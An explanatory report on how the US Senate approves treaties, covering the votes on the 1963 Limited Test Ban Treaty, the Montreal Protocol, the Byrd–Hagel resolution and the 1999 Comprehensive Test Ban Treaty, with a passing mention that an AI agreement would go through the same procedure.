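# How the United States Senate voted on test ban, ozone and climate treaties, and what the votes imply for an AI agreement

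## How does the Senate approve a treaty, and where can approval be blocked?

The president negotiates treaties but can commit the United States to one only if the Senate, the upper house of Congress, approves it. Under Article II of the Constitution, the Senate gives its "Advice and Consent" if two-thirds of the senators present agree, which takes 67 votes when all 100 are present. One party rarely holds two-thirds of the seats, so a contested treaty nearly always needs votes from both parties. The House of Representatives, the lower house, does not vote on the treaty itself.

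Four Senate votes show how outcomes can differ. In 1963 senators approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1988 they approved the Montreal Protocol, an agreement to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1997 they passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which warned about the terms of a climate agreement that diplomats were still negotiating. In 1999 they rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have banned underground tests as well. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would go through the same procedure if the president submitted it as a treaty, though presidents can also make agreements without the two-thirds vote.

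The Senate does not ratify treaties, as the U.S. Senate's *Treaties* page explains, although news reports often say it does. Senators vote on a resolution of ratification, the text by which they give their consent. The president then ratifies the treaty, which formally binds the country. Between the first signature and the last there are many veto points, or stages at which a person or group can stop the agreement, in several cases by doing nothing.

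### Why two-thirds?

The rule goes back to the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, under which nine of the thirteen states had to agree before Congress could make a treaty. In the mid-1780s Spain offered good trade terms if the Americans would give up their demand for access to the Mississippi through New Orleans, which Spain controlled. The northern states wanted the trade and cared little about the river. They had a majority in Congress but not nine states, so the southern states could block the deal, and did.

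Michael Ramsey, a law professor writing in the Heritage Foundation's *The Treaty Clause*, thinks this episode encouraged the framers to keep a supermajority when they wrote the Constitution in 1787. This is an inference, since the Convention's records do not show where the two-thirds proposal came from. It is reasonable because opponents of the Constitution in Virginia cited the Spanish affair when they complained that the new rule was too weak. They asked for two-thirds of all senators, or three-quarters of those present.

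Others thought the two-thirds requirement too strong. James Wilson of Pennsylvania objected that it let a minority control the majority, and Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts moved to let a majority of the whole Senate approve treaties. Gerry's motion failed by 6 votes to 5. Wilson also proposed giving the House a vote on treaties, which failed 10 to 1. Roger Sherman of Connecticut had argued that treaties needed secrecy, which a smaller body could keep. As Ramsey reconstructs the framers' reasoning, Congress can repeal an unwise law, but the country cannot so easily withdraw from an unwise treaty, because it is a promise to a foreign power.

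### From signature to the Senate floor

The president's negotiators sign a treaty when they have agreed on the text. Signing does not yet bind the United States to carry out the treaty, but under international law a country that has signed should not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

The framers probably expected senators to advise the president during negotiations. George Washington tried this in August 1789, when he went to the Senate in person to ask about a pending treaty. The senators referred the matter to a committee, Washington lost his temper, and he never went back for advice. Presidents since then have generally brought the Senate a finished document. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), senators can often do little except accept or reject the text, especially when many countries have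 traded concessions to reach it. Some presidents have partly addressed this by inviting senators to observe the talks.

The president next formally sends the treaty to the Senate, a step called transmittal. Presidents choose when to do this, and one who expects to lose the vote can hold back a signed treaty indefinitely. A new president can also decline to submit a treaty that a predecessor signed.

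The Senate refers every treaty to its Foreign Relations Committee, whatever the subject. A single senator can briefly delay a treaty at this stage by objecting to the routine request to lift its formal secrecy, as Mike Gravel of Alaska did in 1980 with a tax treaty with Israel, but the full Senate can overrule the objection. Other committees have no formal power to recommend approval or rejection, but they may hold hearings and publish opinions. The Armed Services Committee did so on the test ban in 1963, and later issued a long report against SALT II, the 1979 nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union.

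The chair of the Foreign Relations Committee ordinarily decides whether and when the committee holds hearings and votes on a treaty. The committee can report the treaty to the full Senate with a recommendation for or against, or with none, or it can do nothing. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, but a treaty stays with the committee until the Senate approves it or returns it to the president. The Senate received the Genocide Convention in 1949 and approved it in 1986, after the committee had reported it favourably five times. A majority of senators can take a treaty away from the committee, a step called discharge, which the Senate used for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

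Inaction in committee has stopped more treaties than defeat on the floor. Some treaties stall there because no senator has the time to push them, not because senators oppose them. Most treaties, however, get through within a reasonable time and without much debate. On 21 October 1998, in the closing minutes of a Congress, senators approved 30 treaties in a single vote.

After the committee reports a treaty, it goes on the Executive Calendar, the list of treaties and nominations ready for the full Senate, and normally waits there for at least a day. The majority leader, who heads the larger party in the Senate, then controls whether it moves forward. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the leader can call up the treaty with a motion that cannot be debated, so opponents cannot use long speeches to delay it at this stage. If the leader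 never makes the motion, the treaty returns to the committee when the Congress ends, and the committee has to report it again.

Leaders usually prefer a unanimous consent agreement, which fixes the time and terms of debate. Any one senator can refuse it. On 30 September 1999, Democrats turned down the Republican leader's proposal to vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 7 October. Jesse Helms, the committee's chair, protested the refusal at the start of the Congressional Record's *Remarks by Senators on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). The Senate voted on 13 October. A refusal changes the timetable and gives the objecting senators bargaining power, but it does not by itself stop a leader who is willing to use the ordinary motion.

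### Debate and conditions

On the floor, senators can propose changes to the treaty's text before they turn to the resolution of ratification. They usually agree to skip this first stage, but opponents can insist on it and can also talk at length. Ending debate over their objections (cloture) takes three-fifths of all sworn senators, or 60 in a full Senate. Senators invoked cloture by 87 to 6 in 1992 for START I, another nuclear arms treaty with Moscow, because they feared running out of time before adjournment. Blocking cloture takes 41 senators in a full Senate, which is more than it takes to defeat a treaty. Long debate therefore helps opponents mainly when the session is short or when they would rather avoid a recorded vote.

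The Senate can also say yes with conditions attached. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) sorts them by what they do:

- An amendment changes the text of the treaty. The president has to reopen talks with the other countries, which is seldom practical when there are many of them.
- A reservation changes what the United States owes under the treaty and leaves the text alone. In consenting to limits on incendiary weapons, for example, senators reserved the right to use them where that would reduce civilian casualties.
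- An understanding states how the United States reads a term. Senators specified that "armed conflict" in a convention on nuclear terrorism does not include riots.
- A declaration gives the Senate's view on a matter of policy, or on the treaty's status in American law.
- A proviso, sometimes simply called a condition, deals with procedure at home. It may oblige the president to certify a fact, report to Congress or consult a committee.

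Other governments look at a condition's effect and can ignore its label. If an "understanding" changes an obligation, they may treat it as a reservation and object. Even a reservation that draws an objection usually leaves the rest of the treaty in force between the United States and the objecting country.

Senators adopt conditions by simple majority, although the resolution that contains them needs two-thirds. Supporters can therefore win over doubtful colleagues by writing promises into the resolution, and a hostile majority can stop a treaty without voting it down by attaching terms that no foreign government would accept. The Congressional Research Service found that the Senate usually defeats reservations that would really change a treaty's obligations. Some treaties forbid reservations altogether, and the Foreign Relations Committee has complained repeatedly that such clauses intrude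 on the Senate's right to set terms.

A president who ratifies a treaty has to accept the conditions the Senate attached to it. In 1988 the Senate approved a treaty on medium-range missiles on the condition that presidents interpret it as the administration had explained it to senators. Ronald Reagan objected to the condition but ratified the treaty.

### Counting to two-thirds

In the final vote, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, rounded up to a whole number. That means 56 votes if 83 senators vote, 66 if 99 vote, and 67 if all 100 vote. The Treaty of Versailles, the peace treaty with Germany after the First World War, failed in March 1920 despite a majority of 49 to 35, because with 84 senators voting it needed 56 votes.

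Opponents block a treaty if they make up more than a third of the senators voting. That takes 34 senators when 99 or 100 vote, and 28 when 83 vote. Because a treaty needs at least two votes in favour for each vote against, turnout can decide a close case. If 66 senators favour a treaty and 34 oppose it, the treaty fails, but if one of the 34 does not vote, it passes 66 to 33.

In principle, 34 senators could approve a treaty, because that is two-thirds of a quorum of 51, the minimum attendance for business. Even fewer could do so, because the Senate presumes that a quorum is present unless somebody shows otherwise, as the Congressional Research Service's *Voting and Quorum Procedures in the Senate* explains. In the early 1950s, the Senate approved consular agreements with Ireland and the United Kingdom with only two senators in the chamber. The bad publicity led to more roll-call votes, and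 leaders now hold the vote on a major treaty when most senators can attend. About 34 determined opponents are therefore enough to block an important agreement. They may never have to vote, since a leader who expects a treaty to fail has little reason to bring it to the floor.

A senator can also answer "present" in a roll-call vote. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators "present", while the Congressional Research Service describes the practice as two-thirds of those "present and voting". This difference came up in 1999, when Robert Byrd of West Virginia answered "present" on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. If Byrd counted towards the total, the treaty needed 67 of 100 votes and his answer had the same effect as a vote against. If he didn't count, it needed 66 of 99 and his answer had the same effect as an absence. The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and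 Roll Call Vote* (1999) shows that the presiding officer announced that the treaty lacked two-thirds of the senators "present". The question didn't have to be settled, because the treaty received only 48 votes in favour and failed either way.

The Senate can still approve a treaty after voting it down. In June 1978 a tax treaty with Britain failed 49 to 32, short of the required two-thirds. The Senate agreed to reconsider and approved it 82 to 5 four days later. A defeated treaty goes back to the Foreign Relations Committee unless senators pass a separate resolution returning it to the president.

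### After the Senate's consent

If the vote succeeds, the treaty returns to the president, who may still refuse to ratify it because of the Senate's conditions or for any other reason. If the president ratifies it, American officials exchange documents with the other country or, for a treaty among many countries, deposit them at an agreed place. Such a treaty usually takes effect once a set number of governments have deposited theirs, so foreign parliaments and ministries can also delay it.

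Some treaties become American law as soon as they take effect. Others need implementing legislation, an ordinary statute that gives them force over companies and individuals. Creating a crime or spending public money requires action by both houses, so the House of Representatives votes on the legislation even though the Constitution gives it no vote on the treaty itself. The bill then goes to the president like any other. Without the legislation, the United States could owe other countries something that its officials had no legal power or money to deliver. To avoid this, senators sometimes tell the president to hold back the ratification documents until Congress has passed the law. The House can then delay the treaty by not acting on the bill. A later Congress can also pass a statute that overrides the treaty inside the United States.

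### The four votes

Byrd–Hagel was a sense-of-the-Senate resolution, a statement of opinion that passes by simple majority and has no legal force, so it did not go through the treaty approval process. According to the summary in *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*, from Voteview's database of congressional roll calls, it opposed signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind developed countries to new emission limits without also binding developing countries in the same period. Senators passed it in July 1997, before negotiators met in Kyoto that December, so there was not yet a protocol to approve or reject.

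The treaty vote counts come from the same database, under *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 133*, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467* and *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325*.

| Measure | Date | Tally | Type of vote | Votes needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 24 September 1963 | 80–19 | Resolution of ratification | 66 of 99 | 14 above |
| Montreal Protocol | 14 March 1988 | 83–0 | Resolution of ratification | 56 of 83 | 27 above |
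| Byrd–Hagel resolution | 25 July 1997 | 95–0 | Sense-of-the-Senate resolution | 48 of 95 | 47 above |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 13 October 1999 | 48–51, one "present" | Resolution of ratification | 66 of 99, or 67 of 100 counting "present" | 18 or 19 short |

Fifteen of the 80 senators who supported the 1963 test ban treaty would have had to change sides to defeat it. The Montreal Protocol would have passed even if all 17 senators who missed the vote had opposed it. The test ban treaty rejected in 1999 fell short of a simple majority, and at least 18 of its opponents would have had to switch to save it. The Byrd–Hagel resolution, which received 95 votes, was not binding, so senators who voted for it could still support a later climate treaty. But 34 of them could have blocked one by holding to the position they had voted for.

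## Why did the 1963 test ban win 80 votes?

In March 1963 Frank Church, a Democratic senator from Idaho, told a Harvard audience that the Senate would probably reject a nuclear test ban if President John F. Kennedy submitted one that year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement*. That September, the Senate voted 80 to 19 for a test ban. By then negotiators had excluded underground tests from the ban, and Kennedy had promised in writing that the United States would continue them.

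### A ban without inspectors

The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground if the radioactive debris stays within the testing country's borders. The treaty has no end date, but a country can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and Kennedy sent it to the Senate three days later.

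The three governments had tried for years to ban every kind of test, but they kept failing to agree on underground tests, which instruments in other countries could not reliably detect. American officials therefore wanted a right to inspect suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union. In February 1963 the US arms control agency was still recommending a fixed quota of inspections, according to a memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), the heads of the armed services. The Chiefs opposed the full ban that the US government was then drafting. In another memorandum, to Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, they warned that the Soviet Union could develop important weapons by testing secretly below the level of detection while the United States complied with the ban.

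The Moscow talks in July began as an attempt at a full ban and ran into the same problem, as the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* recounts. The negotiators then settled for a ban in the three environments where they trusted their instruments to detect tests. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Kennedy told senators that the treaty prohibited "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police".

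Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, testified that a government could not test above one kiloton in the atmosphere, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb's power, and be reasonably sure of escaping detection. *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reported that the hearings spent little time on detection and that nobody made a technical argument for on-site inspection. The day before the final vote, John Tower, a Texas Republican, proposed delaying the treaty until the original parties had added a system of inspections. The Senate rejected his proposal by 76 to 16, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129*.

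A limited ban also had supporters in both parties before the Moscow talks. Dwight Eisenhower, Kennedy's Republican predecessor, had proposed one in 1959. In May 1963 Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, and other senators introduced a resolution in favour of offering the Soviet Union a ban on tests that contaminate the air or the oceans.

### How much did fallout count?

Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere scatter radioactive fallout over great distances. In 1961 *Science* published a study in which researchers tested baby teeth from children in St. Louis for strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that can cause cancer. Tilman Ruff, a former co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, says in Live Science's *How many nuclear bombs have been used?* that the study alarmed the public and helped push the United States to sign the treaty.

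Vance Hartke, an Indiana Democrat, made the health argument in the Senate on 11 September (Congressional Record, filed as the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1963). He said that ending the tests might save infants from death and crippling, so the treaty would be useful even if it lasted only a day, a week or a month. This argument did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union, which Hartke expected to break the treaty. But before turning to fallout, he had questioned the Foreign Relations Committee's chair, J. William Fulbright, about the wartime use of nuclear weapons, and had welcomed Kennedy's assurance that underground tests would continue.

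Military questions took up more of the argument than fallout did. Only one of the ten points in Kennedy's message to the Senate was about fallout, and it was two sentences long. FAS listed three main disputes at the hearings, none of them about health: whether to accept military limits while the Soviet Union still hoped to spread communism, whether the Soviets were ahead in some critical type of weapon, and whether American weapons needed more atmospheric tests. Kennedy's emphasis was different in public, where he spoke of what the treaty would do for "our children and children's children" (*The President's News Conference*, 12 September 1963). Fear of fallout probably helped make the ban popular, but it could not reassure a senator who worried about falling behind in weapons.

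### The Joint Chiefs name their price

On 12 August the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out their position in the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They would accept a limited ban if it did not lock in an important Soviet lead, if successful cheating could not seriously upset the military balance, and if the United States could withdraw without much delay. A treaty that did not fully meet the first two conditions would have to bring compensating advantages elsewhere.

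The Chiefs concluded that the treaty had military disadvantages. They believed the Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful weapons and the United States could not catch up under the ban. They also expected the Soviets to erode the American lead in small battlefield weapons by testing underground. Neither country could test complete weapons in realistic conditions. The Chiefs considered secret Soviet tests a relatively minor danger, because large ones might be detected and tests in outer space would be difficult and expensive.

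The Chiefs supported the treaty because they judged that its political benefits could outweigh these disadvantages. It might widen the split between the Soviet Union and China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The Chiefs also admitted that they had not previously put much value on the very large weapons that the treaty would rule out.

Their most serious worry was "euphoria in the West", meaning that Americans and their allies would relax and stop paying for defence. To prevent this, they asked for four safeguards, programmes the United States could run on its own without breaking the treaty. A month later, Kennedy promised the Senate all four, in different words, in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963).

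| What the Joint Chiefs asked for | What Kennedy promised |
|---|---|
| A "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests | Vigorous underground testing, with the staff, equipment and money it needed |
| Modern nuclear laboratories that could attract and keep scientists | Strong weapons laboratories, and forces able to destroy an attacker even after a surprise strike |
| Facilities for resuming atmospheric tests promptly | Readiness to resume, and a right to do so at once if the Soviets tested in violation of the treaty |
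| Better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work | Expanded and improved detection of violations |

Almost nobody at the hearings questioned the need for safeguards, according to FAS, though some technical witnesses doubted that the treaty required a large increase in activity. When senators asked whether the country could safely wait out the treaty's notice period, George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, pointed out that a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop. The administration nevertheless said it would expand underground testing beyond its existing plans for 1964. Several witnesses observed that a treaty on these terms might speed up the arms race.

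### Dirksen and the letter

The Senate's two party leaders, the Democrat Mike Mansfield and the Republican Everett Dirksen, visited Kennedy on 9 September and suggested a written statement to calm doubtful senators. Kennedy's letter, dated the next day, gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Besides the points that matched the Chiefs' safeguards, he promised to act if anyone used Cuba to get round the treaty, and to seek agreement on peaceful atmospheric explosions if they became useful. He said that East Germany's signature would not mean that Washington recognised its government. He also made clear that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, a clarification Eisenhower had suggested to the Foreign Relations Committee.

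Kennedy wrote that officials had already told Senate committees all this. The letter therefore added little new policy, but it gave senators a public commitment from the president to quote. Dirksen read it aloud in the Senate on 11 September.

Dirksen's support mattered because Democrats could not be sure of reaching two-thirds alone. They held about that share of the seats, but many southern Democrats were conservatives who distrusted the treaty. Time's *The Congress* reported that Dirksen had "grave doubts" at first. According to Fascinating Politics' *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a history blog post that draws on the *CQ Almanac*, the Joint Chiefs persuaded Dirksen, and public endorsements from Eisenhower and former Vice President Richard Nixon helped persuade other Republicans. Dirksen argued that rejecting the treaty would leave the country in "an awkward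 and difficult position" and help Soviet propagandists portray Americans as warmongers.

The Congressional Research Service gives Kennedy's letter more of the credit, saying that its assurances were instrumental in winning Dirksen's support, and with it the Senate's. The order of events makes this less certain. The Press (1963), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that Dirksen had announced his vote while the letter was still on its way, and that he expected the letter to be "extremely helpful" in calming other senators. Dirksen had asked for the letter and presumably knew roughly what it would contain, so the promise of it may still have influenced him. But the letter probably had more influence on senators who had not yet announced their votes. Hartke, for one, cited the assurances at some length on the day Dirksen read them out.

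### The case against the treaty

Edward Teller, the physicist who had led the development of the hydrogen bomb, was the treaty's most prominent scientific opponent. He thought there was a good chance that the Soviet Union had gained a decisive lead from its large test series of 1961 and 1962. In his view, Soviet scientists had learned how to defend against missiles, which was why Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was willing to sign in 1963 after refusing in 1960. Teller believed the treaty would stop the Americans from learning the same thing.

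In Teller's worst case, the Soviets would install a missile defence, renounce the treaty in a day and carry out 100 or 500 explosions in the following week to check that the defence worked. The United States would be lucky to begin useful tests within three months. Teller told senators that the Soviets "will have won the world" if their defence worked.

Other scientists disagreed about what a missile defence needed. Brown said the main difficulty was finding and tracking many warheads among decoys, and that nuclear tests had little to do with this. Herbert York, Brown's predecessor at the Pentagon, expected missiles to keep a large advantage over defences and wanted the United States to concentrate on getting its own missiles through. McNamara claimed the treaty would slow Soviet progress and so prolong the American lead in technology, but he conceded that underground tests could not fully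 show how well a warhead would survive a nearby blast. Supporters answered that atmospheric tests would also leave large uncertainties, since Americans could not run them against Soviet defences.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that many senators could not understand why qualified scientists contradicted one another. FAS had sent witnesses to support the treaty, and its newsletter is harsh about Teller. But the disagreement went beyond Teller. John Foster, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, testified against the treaty, while Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, supported it.

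John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat, led the most organised opposition inside the Senate. He chaired the Armed Services Committee's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, which had been holding hearings on test bans since September 1962. Six of its seven members backed a 25-page report concluding that the treaty would bring "serious, and perhaps formidable, military and technical disadvantages". The Federation of American Scientists noted that the report quoted only three American generals and a Soviet marshal. The subcommittee had taken its testimony in secret and could not clear the transcripts for publication before the vote, although senators could read them in its office.

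Stennis explained his decision to colleagues on 6 September, in the part of the Congressional Record filed as the CIA's *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test Ban* (1963). He had found nothing in the treaty to offset its military risks. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the treaty had military disadvantages. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether better relations with Moscow, a divided communist bloc and fewer nuclear powers were likely enough to make up for them, a question that technical evidence could not settle.

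Some opponents argued that Soviet promises were worthless, citing a claim that Moscow had broken 50 of 52 agreements. Fulbright replied that the list included minor matters, such as credits to Yugoslavia, and that Moscow had broken few important treaties since Joseph Stalin's death in 1953. It had kept the ones that served its interests, including the Antarctic Treaty. Opponents could also point out that the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961 after a pause of almost three years. Fulbright answered that each government had announced its pause separately and none had signed an agreement.

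Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican who ran for president the next year, wanted to make the treaty conditional on the Soviets withdrawing their troops from Cuba. When Democrats asked whether he would then vote for it, he admitted that he would not, according to Time. Kennedy did not need Goldwater's vote to get the treaty approved.

### From the committee to the roll call

The Foreign Relations Committee recommended the treaty by 16 votes to 1 after nearly three weeks of hearings, in which members of the Armed Services and Atomic Energy committees took part. Stennis's report came out as the floor debate opened on 9 September, but Dirksen announced his support for the treaty the same day. Stennis and Richard Russell of Georgia, who chaired the full Armed Services Committee, also declared their opposition, but FAS judged that this apparently came too late to change many votes. Two Democrats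 with reputations in military affairs, Henry Jackson and Stuart Symington, supported the treaty without much enthusiasm.

Most Americans supported the treaty. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reports a poll taken before the Moscow talks began. A later Gallup poll found 63% in favour and 17% against. Letters opposing the treaty arrived mostly towards the end of the debate. A researcher interviewed senators and aides the following spring, and most of them thought that organisers had prompted the letters.

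On 6 September, one senator described the pressure to approve the treaty. He said that people writing to him and most of his colleagues thought it would remove the danger of nuclear war, and that 86 countries had signed before the committee finished its report. He complained that the country had been "blackjacked" into approving it, but said he would reluctantly vote yes because a refusal could destroy America's claim to moral leadership.

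Both sides eventually accepted a unanimous consent agreement that allowed an hour of debate on each proposed change and set the final vote for 10:30 a.m. on 24 September (U.S. Senate, *Executive Calendar*, 1963). Opponents could have refused these terms but did not, which suggests that they no longer expected to gain from delay. *Time* wrote afterwards that only the size of the majority had been in serious doubt.

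Opponents proposed conditions on the last full day. Besides the reservation on inspections, Tower offered one that would have delayed American ratification until the Soviet Union paid what it owed for United Nations peace and security operations. The Senate rejected it 82 to 11 (Voteview, *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 128*).

Tower won much more support for an understanding he proposed with Russell Long, a Louisiana Democrat, which stated that the treaty did not prevent the use of nuclear weapons in war. Mansfield moved to table it, which kills a proposal without a direct vote, and won by 61 to 33. Republicans opposed Mansfield's motion by 17 to 15, and Democrats supported it by 46 to 16. Thirty-four votes would have defeated the treaty itself, so the leaders could not dismiss the senators who wanted this assurance. But Kennedy had already given it in the letter, and at least 13 of the 33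 voted for the treaty the next day.

In the final roll call, 55 Democrats and 25 Republicans voted for the treaty, and 11 Democrats and 8 Republicans voted against it. The 55 Democratic votes were 11 short of the 66 the treaty needed. Nine of the Democratic opponents came from the South. The Republican opponents included Goldwater and Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, a centrist.

### Did it pass because it cost the weapons programme so little?

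The test counts support this explanation. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015) lists 815 American underground tests, excluding 24 joint tests with Britain. Of the 815, 132 took place by the end of 1963 and 683 between 1964 and 1992. From 1964 to 1968 the United States averaged about 46 underground tests a year. In the 1950s it averaged 19 tests a year of all kinds, by FAS's count.

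The treaty did not cause all of this increase. The United States had already stepped up its testing, with 96 tests in 1962 alone, partly because officials expected a ban. But the ban did not stop American scientists from developing new weapons. In 1971 a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, said that underground tests since 1963 had made possible two new missile systems, Poseidon and Minuteman III, that were far more effective against defended targets than they would otherwise have been. A 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books called disarmament negotiations a "theater of delusion" and the 1963 treaty their outstanding example.

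Senators did not know in advance how little the United States would lose under the treaty. The Congressional Research Service describes the value of underground testing as a key uncertainty in 1963, and the Joint Chiefs had told senators to expect real losses. The losses stayed small partly because the Chiefs and senators had insisted on a large underground testing programme before agreeing to the treaty. The vote is therefore best explained by what senators had been promised. The Chiefs made their support conditional on continued testing, and several senators relied on the Chiefs. No source shows how many votes the treaty would have lost without the safeguards, but a loss of 15 would have defeated it.

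The treaty's defenders can reply that it reduced fallout as intended. The United States carried out 206 atmospheric tests before the treaty took effect and none afterward. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 528 atmospheric tests worldwide and credits the treaty with ending most such testing. But France and China refused to sign, and both tested in the atmosphere after 1963. The United Nations puts their atmospheric totals at about 50 for France and more than 20 for China. Many underground explosions also leaked radioactive material.

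Defenders also point to the agreements that followed. The three governments said in the treaty's preamble that they wanted to end all nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons in treaties of 1974 and 1976. The Senate approved both by 98 to 0 in 1990, after negotiators had strengthened the verification terms. Countries that had joined the 1963 treaty later campaigned to turn it into a full ban, and St. Louis Public Radio (2013) traces the negotiations that began in 1993 partly to their efforts. The 1963 treaty probably made these steps easier, though the 1993 negotiations began thirty years later, after the Cold War had ended.

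The bargain with the Chiefs also worked against a full ban, because its first safeguard promised the underground tests that such a ban would stop. Those tests continued until September 1992. FAS noted in September 1963 that senators' reluctance was reportedly already discouraging Kennedy from going further with arms control. Other parts of the bargain were easier to drop, because Kennedy had made the promises in a letter that did not bind later presidents. President Gerald Ford reduced the commitment on atmospheric tests to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress barred spending on it in 1993. In 1999, supporters of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty tried to avoid the weakness of Kennedy's letter by writing safeguards into the resolution of ratification.

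## Why did no senator vote against the Montreal Protocol?

The hard bargaining over the Montreal Protocol was finished by the time it reached the Senate in December 1987, whereas senators and generals were still bargaining over the test ban a few weeks before the 1963 vote. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had fought over the protocol that spring, and Reagan had settled the dispute in June. American chemical producers had come to prefer international limits to U.S.-only limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already had the legal power to carry out the cuts the treaty required.

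The treaty covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam, solvents and spray cans, and halons, which they used in fire extinguishers. These chemicals destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, so more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. The 1987 text froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20% by 1994 and 50% by 1999. It froze halon consumption somewhat later and scheduled no cuts.

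### Twelve weeks in the Senate

The United States signed the Protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987. Reagan (1987) sent it to the Senate on 21 December and asked for "early and favorable consideration". Congress adjourned the next day and came back on 25 January. The Foreign Relations Committee reported the treaty on 19 February without proposing any reservation, and the Senate approved it on 14 March. This was quick compared with the 1974 and 1976 treaties on underground tests, which were still on the U.S. Senate's calendar in early March, a year after the committee reported them.

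The State Department's executive secretary, Melvyn Levitsky, then forwarded the ratification document to the White House (Levitsky, *Ratification of the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1988). Reagan signed it on 5 April. Only Mexico had ratified the protocol earlier, according to the Climate Institute's *U.S. Follows Mexico, Ratifies Ozone Treaty* (1988).

In his signing statement, Reagan referred to the Senate's "unanimous approval" (Reagan Library, 1988). That is accurate for the votes cast, but the 17 absences show neither support nor opposition. Nine months before the vote, two senators had voted against a resolution in favour of a strong ozone treaty. If any senators still opposed the treaty in March 1988, they did not record a vote.

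### Why the producers came round

In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, while most other countries went on using them. American producers opposed any further controls until 16 September 1986, when their main lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, accepted that governments might reasonably limit the growth of production capacity worldwide. This was much weaker than a 50% cut. By June 1987 the industry officially favoured at least a global freeze, according to a letter from Secretary of State George Shultz to colleagues. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, attached the letter to a briefing in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987).

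The producers had reason to expect American rules if the talks failed. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued EPA, and under the settlement a court ordered the agency to issue a proposed decision on further CFC regulation by 1 May 1987 and a final one by 1 November. Bills in both houses of Congress would have cut American CFCs by up to 95% regardless of what other countries did. A treaty would at least bind the producers' foreign competitors too. Shultz called controls on the United States alone "the worst possible outcome" for its industry and consumers.

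Shultz also thought the cuts were affordable. He understood from contacts with industry that companies could make the first cut, of 20%, with products and processes they already had. The next cut, of 30%, would require new substitutes, but companies would have eight to twelve years to develop them.

Some companies that used CFCs still wanted a weaker treaty, while some senators and environmental groups wanted a stronger one. But Sofaer and Negroponte (1987), the State Department officials who prepared the treaty for the Senate, reported in *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol* that there was general agreement that the United States should ratify the text as it stood. They had an interest in presenting the treaty as uncontroversial, but the Senate vote, with no one opposed, supported their account.

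### The fight inside the administration

In November 1986 the State Department authorised its negotiators to seek a freeze, followed by cuts that would eventually eliminate most emissions. Early the next year, opponents reopened the question in the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led them, with support from the Commerce Department, the budget office and the White House science office. Paul Gigot, a White House fellow who worked with the council, preferred a freeze and asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down.

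By June most agencies accepted a freeze and a 20% cut, and the main dispute was over a further 30% cut. EPA and the State Department wanted the further cut to follow automatically unless governments voted to stop it. Interior and the science office opposed it, and wanted even the 20% cut to depend on a vote in favour after a scientific review in 1990. They also pressed for mandatory verification, for votes weighted towards the large producers, and for most potential producers in developing countries to join. Benedick agreed that these three provisions were desirable but saw the demands for them as part of an effort to prevent a treaty.

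Much of what historians know about this fight comes from Benedick, who was on the winning side. The sides were less fixed than later accounts suggest. The National Security Archive (2024), which published many of the documents, lists the U.S. Trade Representative among the agencies that tried to weaken the treaty, but Benedick's briefing from June 1987 describes that office as leaning towards the State Department's position.

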